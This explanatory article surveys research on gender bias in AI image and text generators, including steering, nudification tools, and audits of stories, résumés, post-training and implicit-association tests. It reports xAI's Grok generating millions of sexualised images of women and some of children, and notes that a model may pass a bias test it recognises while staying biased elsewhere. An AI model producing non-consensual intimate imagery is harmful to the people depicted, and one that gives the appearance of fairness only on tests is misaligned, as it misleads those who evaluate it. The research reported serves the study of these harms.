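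A critical article from the research institute Brookings asks what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice, since it surely can't mean that algorithms must favour discrimination. The question matters to a vendor that finds gender bias in a model and must decide whether removing it counts as neutral engineering or a social agenda.

### Whether steering removes a bias or adds one

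Critics of steering can point out that it is itself a deliberate bias. A user who asks for a surgeon may get a female surgeon because the company added a word to the prompt without telling them. If the user asks for a Viking or a pope, the picture may also be historically false, and a pupil learning the history has no way of knowing that the picture reflects company policy.

Supporters of correction reply that the uncorrected pictures aren't neutral either. They reflect whatever captions people happened to write on websites. In every version of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested, at least 97% of the programmers pictured were men, when the real share is 78%. A developer who has read such an audit and changes nothing has also foreseen the result. If these pictures influence what viewers believe about a job, leaving them uncorrected affects those beliefs too.

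The accuracy argument supports some steering. Raising women's share of the programmers in generated pictures from 3% to 22% makes the pictures more accurate as a group, and a government that asks for truth-seeking should welcome it. Raising the share to 50% needs a different argument, such as that schoolbook pictures should not discourage girls. Neither argument justifies Gemini's pictures of Vikings.

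Much of the remaining objection is to secrecy. A generator could offer several pictures of different people, or let users see and delete the words it has added to their prompt. Doing so would probably also satisfy the order's exception for judgements the user can see. The developer would still have to choose a default for users who need a single picture and accept the first one.

### Tools that undress women

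Some developers build "nudification" tools to make fake nude pictures of real people, and others fail to stop their general-purpose generators from making them. The victims are mostly women. A campaign page from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, reports sexualised fakes of 147 European politicians, 138 of them women. Users choose whom to target, within the safeguards that companies set. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the safeguards of xAI's Grok "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X in the nine days from December 31, 2025, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026)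 estimated that at least 1.8 million of them sexualised women, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that about 23,000 sexualised children. X then limited what its Grok account would produce, but not what Grok's own app and website would. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers tools made for this purpose and tools that lack adequate safeguards when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", so a company can break the law without intending to produce them. The ban doesn't cover pictures that leave intimate parts hidden, which probably excludes many of Grok's bikini images. The day after it began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI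 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites.

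## 2020 to 2026: men, women and power in text written by models

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a model that could write a fluent story or letter from a short prompt. Researchers then began to study who acts, who leads and who obeys in the text such models write. In audits of image generators, they could learn a good deal by counting the women, because most pictures showed one person doing a job. Counting tells them less about text, because a story can have a man and a woman in every scene and still have the man give all the orders.

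### Scoring power and agency

In 2017, Maarten Sap and colleagues developed a common method for studying films by having crowd workers rate about 2,000 verbs for power and agency. Their University of Washington project page, *Power and Agency in films*, defines power as the difference in authority that a verb implies between the person who acts and the person acted on. Agency is how active and in control the verb makes the person who acts appear. For example, a character who "demands" something has more power than one who "implores", and one who "gives" has more agency than one who "accepts" (New, 2018, *Measuring the Power and Agency of Movie Characters*).

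Suppose a model writes "Anders summons Anna. Anna obeys Anders," and raters have judged that a person who "summons" someone is in charge and a person who "obeys" someone is not.

| Sentence | Anders's power | Anna's power | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anders summons Anna. | +1 | −1 | Anders +1 |
| Anna obeys Anders. | +1 | −1 | Anna −1 |
| Total | +2 | −2 | Anders +1, Anna −1 |

Each name appears twice and each person is the subject of one sentence, so a simple count would find perfect equality.

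A program that only looks up verbs makes obvious mistakes. It would probably give "obey" the same score in "Anna refuses to obey Anders" as in "Anna obeys Anders". Raters for *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) therefore judged verbs in whole newspaper sentences, with 300 verbs in each of three languages: English, Spanish and Russian. They still often disagreed, which is reasonable because power is partly a matter of opinion.

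Some studies simplify the method further. *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (2022) combined the power and agency lists, which overlapped by 64%, and divided the number of powerful or active verbs by the total number of words. This score works for an advertisement addressed to one reader, but it can't distinguish between two characters in the same text.

### Early stories and reference letters

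In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) compared stories by the gender that GPT-3 seemed to give the character in the prompt. Female characters were more likely to appear with words about family and looks, and the stories described them as less powerful, even when the prompt used a high-power verb such as "command".

UNESCO reported a similar pattern in 2024. In stories written by Meta's Llama 2 model, women had domestic roles about four times as often as men.

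A biased reference letter can keep someone from getting a job. According to *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), Wan and colleagues found in 2023 that letters written by models described people with men's names as having more agency and leadership potential than people with women's names. The title of the 2023 paper contrasts Kelly, "a warm person", with Joseph, "a role model".

The difference between letters for men and women isn't always so clear. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* examined letters for future orthopaedic surgeons and found no significant difference in length or in broad measures of language. It did find small differences in narrower classes of words, such as pronouns and words about helping others, but could not determine whether these would matter to people reading applications. The prompts came in matched pairs for one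 specialty, which may have left the model less room to invent warm personalities for women.

### Résumés that make women younger

Models can also reproduce a power norm by inventing shorter careers for women. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT, using GPT-4o mini, write résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. They supplied 16 women's names and 16 men's names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and how old they sounded. They collected 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, or 34,560 in total.

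The female applicants were on average 1.6 years younger than men in the same occupation, had graduated 1.3 years more recently, and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When ChatGPT chose the applicants' names and genders itself, the men were again older, by 1.3 years, so the result did not depend on the researchers' list of names.

Guilbeault and colleagues measured how strongly GPT-2 associated 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", with gender and age. It tended to associate the more male categories with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. This pattern probably comes from the text and pictures that people put online.

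The US census shows no clear difference in age between working women and men since 2009, so a model that makes women younger is neither accurate nor even-handed. Labour statistics and equal treatment usually imply different standards for a model, but here they mostly agree. However, the census figures don't give age by sex for each occupation, and women may really be younger in some of the 54 occupations.

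A real applicant would replace the invented dates with her own, which limits the direct harm. The assumption that she is junior could do more harm if a recruiter used the model to assess applicants. When ChatGPT rated the same résumés, it gave older men the highest scores.

### Talking animals, compared with human writers

The University of Washington's study of animal stories, in which only about 2% of the animals were female, compared its results with an earlier survey of people. That survey had asked 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, to continue nearly the same opening, always with the animal going to the river. The table uses figures from *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026). The table's last column leaves out animals with no gender or a neutral one.

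| Writer | No gender or neutral | Male | Female | Male share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |
| Six models, river | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 92% |
| Six models, all four places | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1, all four places | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |

Finkley and colleagues write that models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal. The figure is about five times if only the river stories are compared, which is fairer. The models were also more skewed toward males than published fiction. Nield (2026) reports in *'Virtually Absent'* that male animals appeared twice as often as female ones in 300 popular children's books.

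Finkley and colleagues attribute the lack of female animals to neutral wording. The results for cats and birds support this explanation, because these were the animals people most often made female, and the models described them in neutral terms far more often than people did. But GPT-5.1 used neutral wording less often than the human writers and still produced almost no female animals. Neutral wording may have hidden some female characters, but GPT-5.1 must also have been strongly biased toward males.

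### Answering a question and writing a film

In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models write mostly about men because the models associate most work with men. They first asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 22 kinds of work, from engineering to caring for the elderly, and asked the models the same question. Then, without mentioning gender, they asked the models to write a film, podcast or other piece of media about, for example, a Kenyan person doing that work.

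When asked directly, the five general-purpose models largely agreed with local people (the average correlation was 0.81). The models' answers implied that men did 44% of the work on average, but 66% of the characters the models wrote were men. For cooks, the figures were 16% and 79%. These percentages are rough, because Kazemi and colleagues converted them from a five-point scale and counted a character of unknown gender as halfway between male and female.

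This differs from the amplification that made Google Translate write "he" for every doctor, because a model that always picked the likelier gender would have made nearly every cook a woman. Kazemi and colleagues instead point to films and television, where about three-quarters of characters are men. A model can learn from one kind of text that women do most of the cooking, and from another that the hero of a film is a man.

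UlizaLlama3, a model adapted for Kenya, was the only one whose characters were more often female than its answers implied. Its developers had trained it further on conversations that came mostly from pregnant women and new mothers. A single model is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect if training text matters.

Outside the United States, the shift towards men was small and statistically uncertain when the prompts were in English. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but there was no effect in Hausa. A company that tested its model only with English prompts about "an Indian person" would have missed most of the shift that appeared in Hindi.

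Grammar may partly explain this. Hindi verbs usually show the subject's gender, and writers often use the masculine for an unknown person. Yoruba and Swahili have no separate words for "he" and "she", so a reader has to rely on names and other clues. Kazemi and colleagues used another language model to label each character's gender, and its labels matched those of two human annotators 97% of the time when both had settled on a gender. That check excludes characters whose gender either annotator found unclear, and the model may have labelled those characters as men. Grammar can't fully explain the shift, though, because Hausa also marks gender and didn't show it.

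Other stereotypes vary by language too. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had models write open-ended stories and found that harmful associations were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region.

Kazemi and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Asking for diverse and balanced representation pushed every model except UlizaLlama3 too far towards women. For GPT-5.1, the correlation between its output and local people's views fell from 0.45 to −0.22, so it tended to put women in the roles that people associated with men. Asking for realistic demographics avoided this but brought no reliable improvement.

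### Replies to users who hedge

A model can also give different users different help. Van Koevering and Field, at Johns Hopkins University, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style used features that linguists have found more often in women's English, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other style was direct. The researchers then sent both versions of each request to four models.

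The hedged requests tended to get replies with shorter words and easier sentences. GPT-4's emails and job applications were also less formal. Its emails scored 60.2 on a measure of formality when the request was hedged and 63.1 when it was direct. Telling the model to sign the letter with a woman's or a man's name made almost no difference.

An easier letter is not necessarily a worse one, and a score for confidence and social authority did not differ significantly between the two styles. In a small extra test, GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of its own replies. It judged the writer of the reply to the direct request more competent in 25 pairs and the other writer more competent in 11, and called 67 a tie. The split was 39 to 34 on which writer seemed more powerful.

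The lower formality may come partly from conversational text around the letter. In one of the paper's examples, a request to write an email "together" gets a friendly introduction before the draft, while the direct request gets only the email. If the program scored the whole reply, the introduction would lower the formality score even if the two emails were equally good.

The rewritten requests also exaggerated the style. Human raters gave the hedged versions 3.35 out of 5 for realism and the direct ones 4.33. In a large collection of real prompts, about 5% contained a hedge and fewer than 1% contained a tag question. The effect on an ordinary user is therefore probably smaller than in the experiment. It would be the same for a man who hedges as for a woman who does.

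Van Koevering and Field suggest, on weak evidence, that models may treat the style as a sign of gender. Using the internal numbers of a small Llama model, a classifier could identify the style of a request with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. But the model seemed to represent the two largely separately, and the name did not change the replies. The models may be responding only to the informality of the request. Either way, women who write this way would still get the plainer letters.

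### Why other studies find too many women

Some researchers have found that women outnumber men in stories written by models. Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, collected 2,102 ChatGPT stories about workers, using equal numbers of prompts for stereotypically male and female professions. Women were the main characters in 66% of the stories.

| Study | Text | Language | Female characters | Comparison |
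|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillner | Stories about workers | English | 66% | Equal numbers of "male" and "female" professions |
| Kazemi and colleagues | Films, podcasts and other media | English and four others | About 34% | Local people's views of who does the work |
| Finkley and colleagues | Three-sentence animal stories | English | 2% | Stories by people |

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Doctors and nurses have been standard examples of bias for years, so developers have had good reason to train models to write about women at work. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have ignored them. Kazemi and colleagues add that their own prompts named a nationality and a role, and that studies differ in whether they read gender from names or pronouns. Their attempt at balance also showed that adding one sentence can turn a surplus of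 men into a surplus of women.

Gender bias also varies by model. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4o. *When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) had 12 models invent 10,000 people each and found that newer and larger models were not consistently fairer. Some biases shrank in one release and returned in a later one.

A model can also produce too many women and still stereotype them. Cao and colleagues measure the link between two characteristics, such as gender and occupation, with a statistic called Cramér's V:

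V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)))

Here n is the number of invented people, k and r are the numbers of categories, and χ² measures how far the counts are from what they would be if gender and occupation were unrelated. V is 0 if there is no link and 1 if the link is as strong as possible.

Suppose a model invents 100 nurses, 95 of them women, and 100 engineers, 35 of them women. Women are 65% of the total, but χ² is about 79, so Cramér's V, which measures the association between gender and occupation, is √(79/200), or 0.63. In a second model's output, women are 30 of the 100 nurses and 30 of the 100 engineers. That is far below an equal share, but V is 0 because the proportion is the same in both jobs. Which model a critic objects to would therefore depend on whether they count women or look for stereotypes.

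### People who are neither men nor women

Many of these tests leave out non-binary people. Kazemi and colleagues used only two genders so they could compare their results with existing statistics, and Guilbeault and colleagues used only men's and women's names. In the animal stories, the models used "they" for a single character in two of 23,800 stories. Nield reports that people did so in 3% of theirs.

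In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model rewrites text about someone whose gender the writer has not stated. They collected 640 short texts from 100 English speakers and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn each into journalism or make it funnier. If the original used "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time. If it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she" and followed stereotypes in choosing which. For neutral terms such as "healthcare worker", they chose "he" more often than "she".

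The models made these changes most often for people with a title such as "Mrs." or a family role such as "wife". Some of the changes are understandable, since many human editors would also change "they" to "she" after "Mrs. Thompson". Others are harder to defend. When one writer said of a roofer that "they came pretty quickly", Gemini called the roofer "these guys". GPT-4o assumed that Eli Thompson, who had cooked dinner for "the husband", was a woman.

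A writer may use "they" because a person is non-binary or because the writer doesn't know the person's gender, and a model often can't distinguish the two cases. Keeping "they" would be right in both. When GPT-4o rewrote the text about Mrs. Thompson, it kept "they" only inside a quotation and used "she" for her in the sentence before.

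## 2022 to 2026: what alignment training changes and what it leaves

Women were the main characters in two-thirds of the ChatGPT stories about workers that Spillner collected, although web text associates most jobs with men. The most likely cause of the difference is post-training, which became standard for chatbots in 2022. Developers often call it alignment training because they use it to align a model's behaviour with their aims, such as being helpful and not causing offence. On the evidence so far, it puts more women into a model's text but does much less to change which jobs they hold.

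### Three kinds of post-training

A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In supervised fine-tuning, usually the first stage of post-training, developers collect example requests with good answers and adjust the model's internal numbers to make those answers more probable. If many of the examples are stories, and the people or programs that wrote them often named the main character Sarah, the model will also learn to write about Sarah, even though nobody chose the examples for their names.

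Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, after a person or another model has judged which is better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Judges comparing two stories for quality may slightly favour the one about a woman, perhaps because it is warmer. If training continued until the model fitted their judgements perfectly, the effect on gender would be:

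new odds of a woman = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here p is how often judges prefer the woman's story when the two are otherwise alike, and β is a setting that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. If β is 0.1, a common value, and p is 55%, the odds of a story about a woman rise by a factor of (0.55/0.45)^10, or about 7.4. A model that began by writing about women half the time would end up doing so 88% of the time. Real training normally stops well short of this, and real pairs differ in many other ways. Still, a preference too slight for any judge to notice could have a visible effect.

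The third kind of training gives the model tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems, and rewards correct answers. This can change how the model portrays gender in stories, even though the tasks have nothing to do with gender, because training adjusts the same internal numbers that the model uses to write stories.

Developers can also train against gender stereotypes directly, for instance by asking judges to give stereotyped stories lower scores. Someone who sees only the finished model can't tell a deliberate correction from a side effect.

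### Four versions of OLMo 3

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo 3 models after each stage of training, along with the training data. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) compared four versions of one small OLMo 3 model: the base model, before any post-training, and the versions after fine-tuning, after DPO and after training on checkable rewards. Each version wrote about people in 15 occupations, with and without a university education.

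Half of the 19,200 narratives followed a prompt that stated the person's gender. For the other half, a second language model inferred the gender from the narrative. When the researchers tested this second model on the first half, it was right 90.5% of the time.

The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after the final stage. Odds are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. If half of the base model's engineers were women, the odds would be 1, and multiplying them by 3.14 would raise the share of women to 3.14/(1 + 3.14), or 76%.

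The table's other figures follow from that invented 50% for engineers and the study's estimates of how the occupations and stages differ.

| Share of women | Base model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 97% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Chef | 62% | 79% | 82% | 84% |
| Engineer | 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| Mechanic | 7% | 14% | 16% | 18% |
| Carpenter | 3% | 6% | 7% | 8% |

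Training raises the share of women among engineers by 26 percentage points but among carpenters by only about five, so carpenters remain almost all men, while secretaries remain almost all women. By the study's estimates, a secretary's odds of being a woman are more than a thousand times a carpenter's, a far larger difference than the threefold increase in odds from training. The calculation assumes that training multiplied the odds equally in every occupation, so the real changes were probably less uniform.

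The evidence that women became more common after post-training is stronger than the evidence that every stage contributed. The 95% confidence intervals for the three stages overlap heavily (1.72 to 3.11 for fine-tuning, 2.14 to 4.62 for the last stage). The base model could not follow instructions, so it received a differently worded prompt, which may account for part of the first increase. Both prompts mentioned gender and ethnicity as details to fill in, which could have affected a model trained on sensitive topics more than one without that training.

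The surplus of women was also present before post-training. The base model gave women a higher share than US labour statistics do in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered for the study.

They searched the institute's 2.1 million fine-tuning examples for the cause of the increase. Words such as "she" and "mother" occurred 7.7% more often than words such as "he" and "father". A model that copied this mix would have odds of about 1.08 to 1, far too low to explain a factor of 2.31. Most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men, which should have pushed the model the other way.

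But the search could have missed the cause. The researchers determined the gender of each occupation from what users had written in the examples, whereas fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to produce the answers. A count over all the examples also can't show whether the stories among them were mostly about women. And the audit did not cover the preference pairs, where a slight imbalance can have a large effect. If nobody at the institute intended to influence gender, the increase is an unanticipated bias, but the study did not investigate anyone's intentions.

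Among narratives with a stated gender, post-training made the stories about men much more varied in content but had a much smaller effect on those about women. In the base model, women's stories were slightly more varied than men's. The finished model's stories included more women, but the women's stories were about half a standard deviation less varied than the men's.

### More women in the same order of jobs

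*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) studied an earlier OLMo model, beginning with its pretraining text, from which it sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and the most female was "homemaker", at 84.8%. The base model slightly exaggerated this shortage of women. Here too, fine-tuning and preference training reduced the shortage, but stereotypes about which jobs women do persisted.

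The earlier base model therefore underrepresented women, while the OLMo 3 base model overrepresented them. Differences in the prompts may explain some of this. Another possible reason is that newer training data contains more text written by chatbots, so a base model can inherit the effects of another model's post-training.

Commercial models follow much the same pattern. For *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), Chen, Zhan and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. They inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five.

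Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations from most female to most male and compared each model's ranking with people's ratings of the same jobs. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of job pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. For one version of Google's Gemma 2 it was 0.72, so about 86% of the pairs were in the same order. All ten models matched the ratings more closely than they matched labour statistics.

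Part of that difference may come from how the US government groups jobs. Its figures combine writers and authors, for example, while people rated them separately, so the official figures rank occupations less finely. The ratings come from a study published in 2003, and the models still followed them fairly well two decades later.

Chen and colleagues tested whether post-training caused the surplus of women by comparing GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that wrote about men in 82% of its stories. This comparison is weak evidence because GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and learned from different text. The OLMo comparisons are more convincing because the versions before and after post-training share the same pretraining.

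### When a correction goes too far

Correcting one stereotype can leave its counterpart untouched or create a new difference in treatment. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) gave three OpenAI models sentences in the style of young schoolchildren, with spelling mistakes, and asked the models to imagine the writer. All three always imagined the child who wanted to be a nurse as a girl. For the child who wanted to be a firefighter, GPT-3.5 always imagined a girl, GPT-4 usually did, and GPT-4o always imagined a boy.

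Fulgu and Capraro scored each model's answers from 0, if it always followed the stereotype, to 1, if it never did. On sentences with stereotypically male content, GPT-3.5 scored 0.54, GPT-4 0.31 and GPT-4o 0.25. On stereotypically female ones, no model scored above 0.05. The models had relaxed the gender norm only for girls, who sometimes played football in the answers, while boys almost never did ballet or played with dolls.

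One of GPT-3.5's mistakes is hard to explain without some training in favour of diversity. Given a child's description of their self-portrait as a boy with blond curls, the model identified the writer as a girl in nine of ten responses. When asked why, it mentioned diversity in five of those nine cases. However, a model's explanation of its answer is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer.

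The second half of the study concerned violence. GPT-4 rated the statement that it would be acceptable to harm someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, using a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement).

| Harm | To a woman | To a man |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Abuse | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Torture | 4.3 | 4.7 |

The difference for torture was not statistically significant. In a longer scenario, in which violence against one person would yield the code to disarm a bomb, GPT-4's average rating was 6.4 when a woman attacked a man and 1.75 when a man attacked a woman. Yet when Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 to rank the same harms by how wrong they were, it did not distinguish by gender and usually ranked killing as the most wrong.

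They attribute the ratings to post-training, because harassment and abuse are central to public debate about violence against women and torture is not. This is plausible, but they could not test it without a version of GPT-4 from before post-training. The pretraining text probably also condemns the abuse of women more often than the abuse of men. The idea that women need special protection is an old gender norm, so the ratings may reflect tradition as well as overcorrection.

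A developer may have specified a correction without foreseeing where else it would apply, as happened with Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers. The remedy is to test the correction on men as well as women, and on cases very different from the ones that prompted it.

### Direct questions and word lists

Post-training has changed answers to direct questions far more thoroughly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 three standard tests. One, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), includes questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. An invented example is "A man and a woman applied for an engineering job. Who is bad at maths?" On such questions, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. It also treated groups much alike in free text and 70 yes-or-no decisions.

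Bai and colleagues then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a task based on the Implicit Association Test, which researchers had earlier adapted for word vectors. The prompt contains a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and asks the model to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is:

bias = share of home words given to Julia + share of office words given to Ben − 1

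A score of 1 means that every word followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall leaning. If Julia gets three of the seven home words and Ben gets six of the seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. Bai and colleagues give this example, but their printed formula divides by the number of words each name received, which would give 0.35.

In one answer, GPT-4 assigned five of seven science subjects to "boy" and five of seven arts subjects to "girl", a score of 0.43. Bai and colleagues describe this as a 250% greater likelihood of linking science with boys. The increase is actually 150%, because five is 2.5 times the two science subjects assigned to "girl".

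Another list tested a power norm by mixing words for power, such as "leader" and "command", with words meant to suggest a lack of it, such as "supporter" and "advocate". On average, the models assigned more of the words meant to suggest a lack of power to women's names. The choice of words matters, since an advocate may be a powerful lawyer. But the models also linked women with home and the arts. The larger models generally had stronger biases.

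To test whether such associations affected choices, Bai and colleagues had the models write short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and then asked the models who should lead which. Seven of the eight models tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management workshop. GPT-4 did this even though it overwhelmingly rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people.

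These two results conflict less than they may seem to. The workshop question gives no qualifications and forces a choice, so any leaning will appear in the answer. The leaning may also have entered earlier, when the model wrote the profiles. If it had made Julia a florist and Ben an accountant, giving her the wedding workshop would be sensible. GPT-4 came much closer to equal treatment when asked about one person at a time. It recommended that women study science 91% of the time and the humanities 100% of the time.

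### Models that reason before answering

The newest models that Bai and colleagues compared date from early 2024 and answer immediately. Many later models first write out intermediate steps, which developers call reasoning. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, used the length of this reasoning much as psychologists use reaction times. They told a model to put men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the reverse, then gave it one name at a time. In their illustration, the model uses 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) to put "Steve" under "career" and 192 to put it under "family".

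Four of the five models wrote more on all three gender tests when the instruction went against the stereotype. Across all ten tests, which also covered race, age and harmless subjects such as flowers, OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite on the gender tests, writing 48 to 67 more tokens when the instruction followed the stereotype. The abbreviation "IAT", for the Implicit Association Test, appeared in about 16% of its reasoning texts, and most of them discussed bias. But the model named the test more often when the instruction went against the stereotype, which was when it wrote less, so recognising the test doesn't alone explain the reversal.

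The extra tokens are not harmful in themselves. A model may write more to check its reading of an unusual instruction, and the name can still end up where the user wanted it. Lee and Lai provide good evidence that the associations survive post-training in several models, but not that anyone is treated worse because of them.

Reasoning can also change a model's answers. Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' word-list test with and without reasoning in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. The scores are averages over 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

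| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The association of men with careers and women with families fell more than any other except the one between race and guilt. Claude's result is the clearest because the researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they compared two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in ways besides reasoning.

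Apsel and Jones also tested words with no social meaning. "Cause" is neutral but mostly appears near bad things, such as damage, while "restore" mostly appears near good ones. Reasoning did not weaken these associations in any of the models. So reasoning seems to suppress only some of the associations that developers have trained models to avoid, not learned associations in general.

This could be a real improvement if the model is equally even-handed when it recommends someone for a job, or it could be limited to the test. A model that recognises a famous bias test can divide the words evenly between Julia and Ben and still favour Ben in a request that doesn't resemble the test. Apsel and Jones accept that lower scores may not mean less bias elsewhere. The repaired word vectors, which passed the analogy test but were still biased, are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

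### Looking inside the models

Researchers can sometimes look for an association in a model's internal numbers instead of its answers. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) did this for race, comparing Llama 3 models before and after post-training. In the largest model, post-training cut agreement with statements linking "black" to negative ideas, guilt or weapons from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in a word-matching task, the share of such items that the model paired with "black" instead of "white" rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

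Sun and colleagues found that the post-trained version of a smaller Llama 3 model internally treated "black" and "white" in the word lists mainly as colours. They suggest that this is why safeguards against racism did not operate. To test this, they replaced the model's internal numbers for the two words with those from a prompt that was plainly about race. The biased share of answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, so the model's failure to connect the words with race was at least part of the cause.

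This explanation probably doesn't apply to gender. When Sun and colleagues used names typical of Black and white Americans, which can't be mistaken for colours, the large post-trained model chose the Black name for only 38.5% of the negative items. "Julia" and "Ben" indicate gender just as clearly, yet the models in Bai and colleagues' study still sorted words by stereotype. Developers may have trained models harder against linking Black people with crime than against linking women with weddings.

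Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for hidden differences in how three small models represent a user's expertise. They recorded each model's internal numbers as it read sentences by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and by beginners. They then subtracted the beginners' average from the experts' to get a direction, similar to the gender direction in word vectors. A new prompt's expertise score is how far it lies along this direction.

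Fuentes and Mueller changed a model's decisions by adding this direction to its internal numbers or subtracting it. In a test with 111 résumés for an IT job, the smallest model recommended hiring 49.6% of the candidates without the change, 74.6% with the direction added, and 24.8% with it subtracted. They report that scores varied between demographic groups while hiring rates did not differ significantly, and conclude that tests of behaviour can miss a bias inside the model.

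The paper's evidence on gender is thin. It lists gender among the attributes that affect the scores, but its main experiment, on questions about work, found no significant difference between men and women. The score is also an imperfect measure of competence. In the Llama model, rejected candidates often had higher scores than accepted ones.

### Whether word lists predict decisions

Bai and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 by putting a word list and a related decision in the same prompt. Across all the stereotypes, each extra point of bias on the word list multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If GPT-4 gave Julia the wedding workshop half the time at a score of 0, it would do so 73% of the time at a score of 1, and about 60% of the time at 0.43, its score on the science list.

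That is a moderate relationship under favourable conditions. The decisions had the same subjects as the word lists, as Bai and colleagues point out, so they were about as easy to predict as decisions can be. Both tasks were also in one prompt, so GPT-4 had just paired weddings with Julia when it chose a workshop for her, and it may have repeated itself. A stricter test would use separate conversations and decisions that someone might really ask a model to make.

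The human test has a similar difficulty. As Apsel and Jones explain, psychologists have long disputed what it measures, and people's scores correlate only weakly with the attitudes they report. Many once saw the scores as a sign of unconscious prejudice, but the view that they reflect which things a person has often encountered together has gained ground over the past decade. On this view, someone who has mostly seen female nurses will associate women with nursing, whatever they think about who should do the job.

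The second view fits language models well, because pretraining consists of learning which words occur together. But it also makes a high score less informative. Such a score confirms that the training text contained a stereotype and that post-training did not remove it, which is unsurprising unless one expected post-training to erase what a model has learned. Paired tests on résumés can show whether the stereotype affects Anna's job application, which a word list can't.

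Word lists are still useful as a warning because they are easy to run and work on models whose internal values aren't public. Bai and colleagues recommend them for that purpose but don't think the goal should be a score of zero. A model with no trace of the stereotype might be unable to help an employer check a job advertisement for sexism.

### What developers test before release

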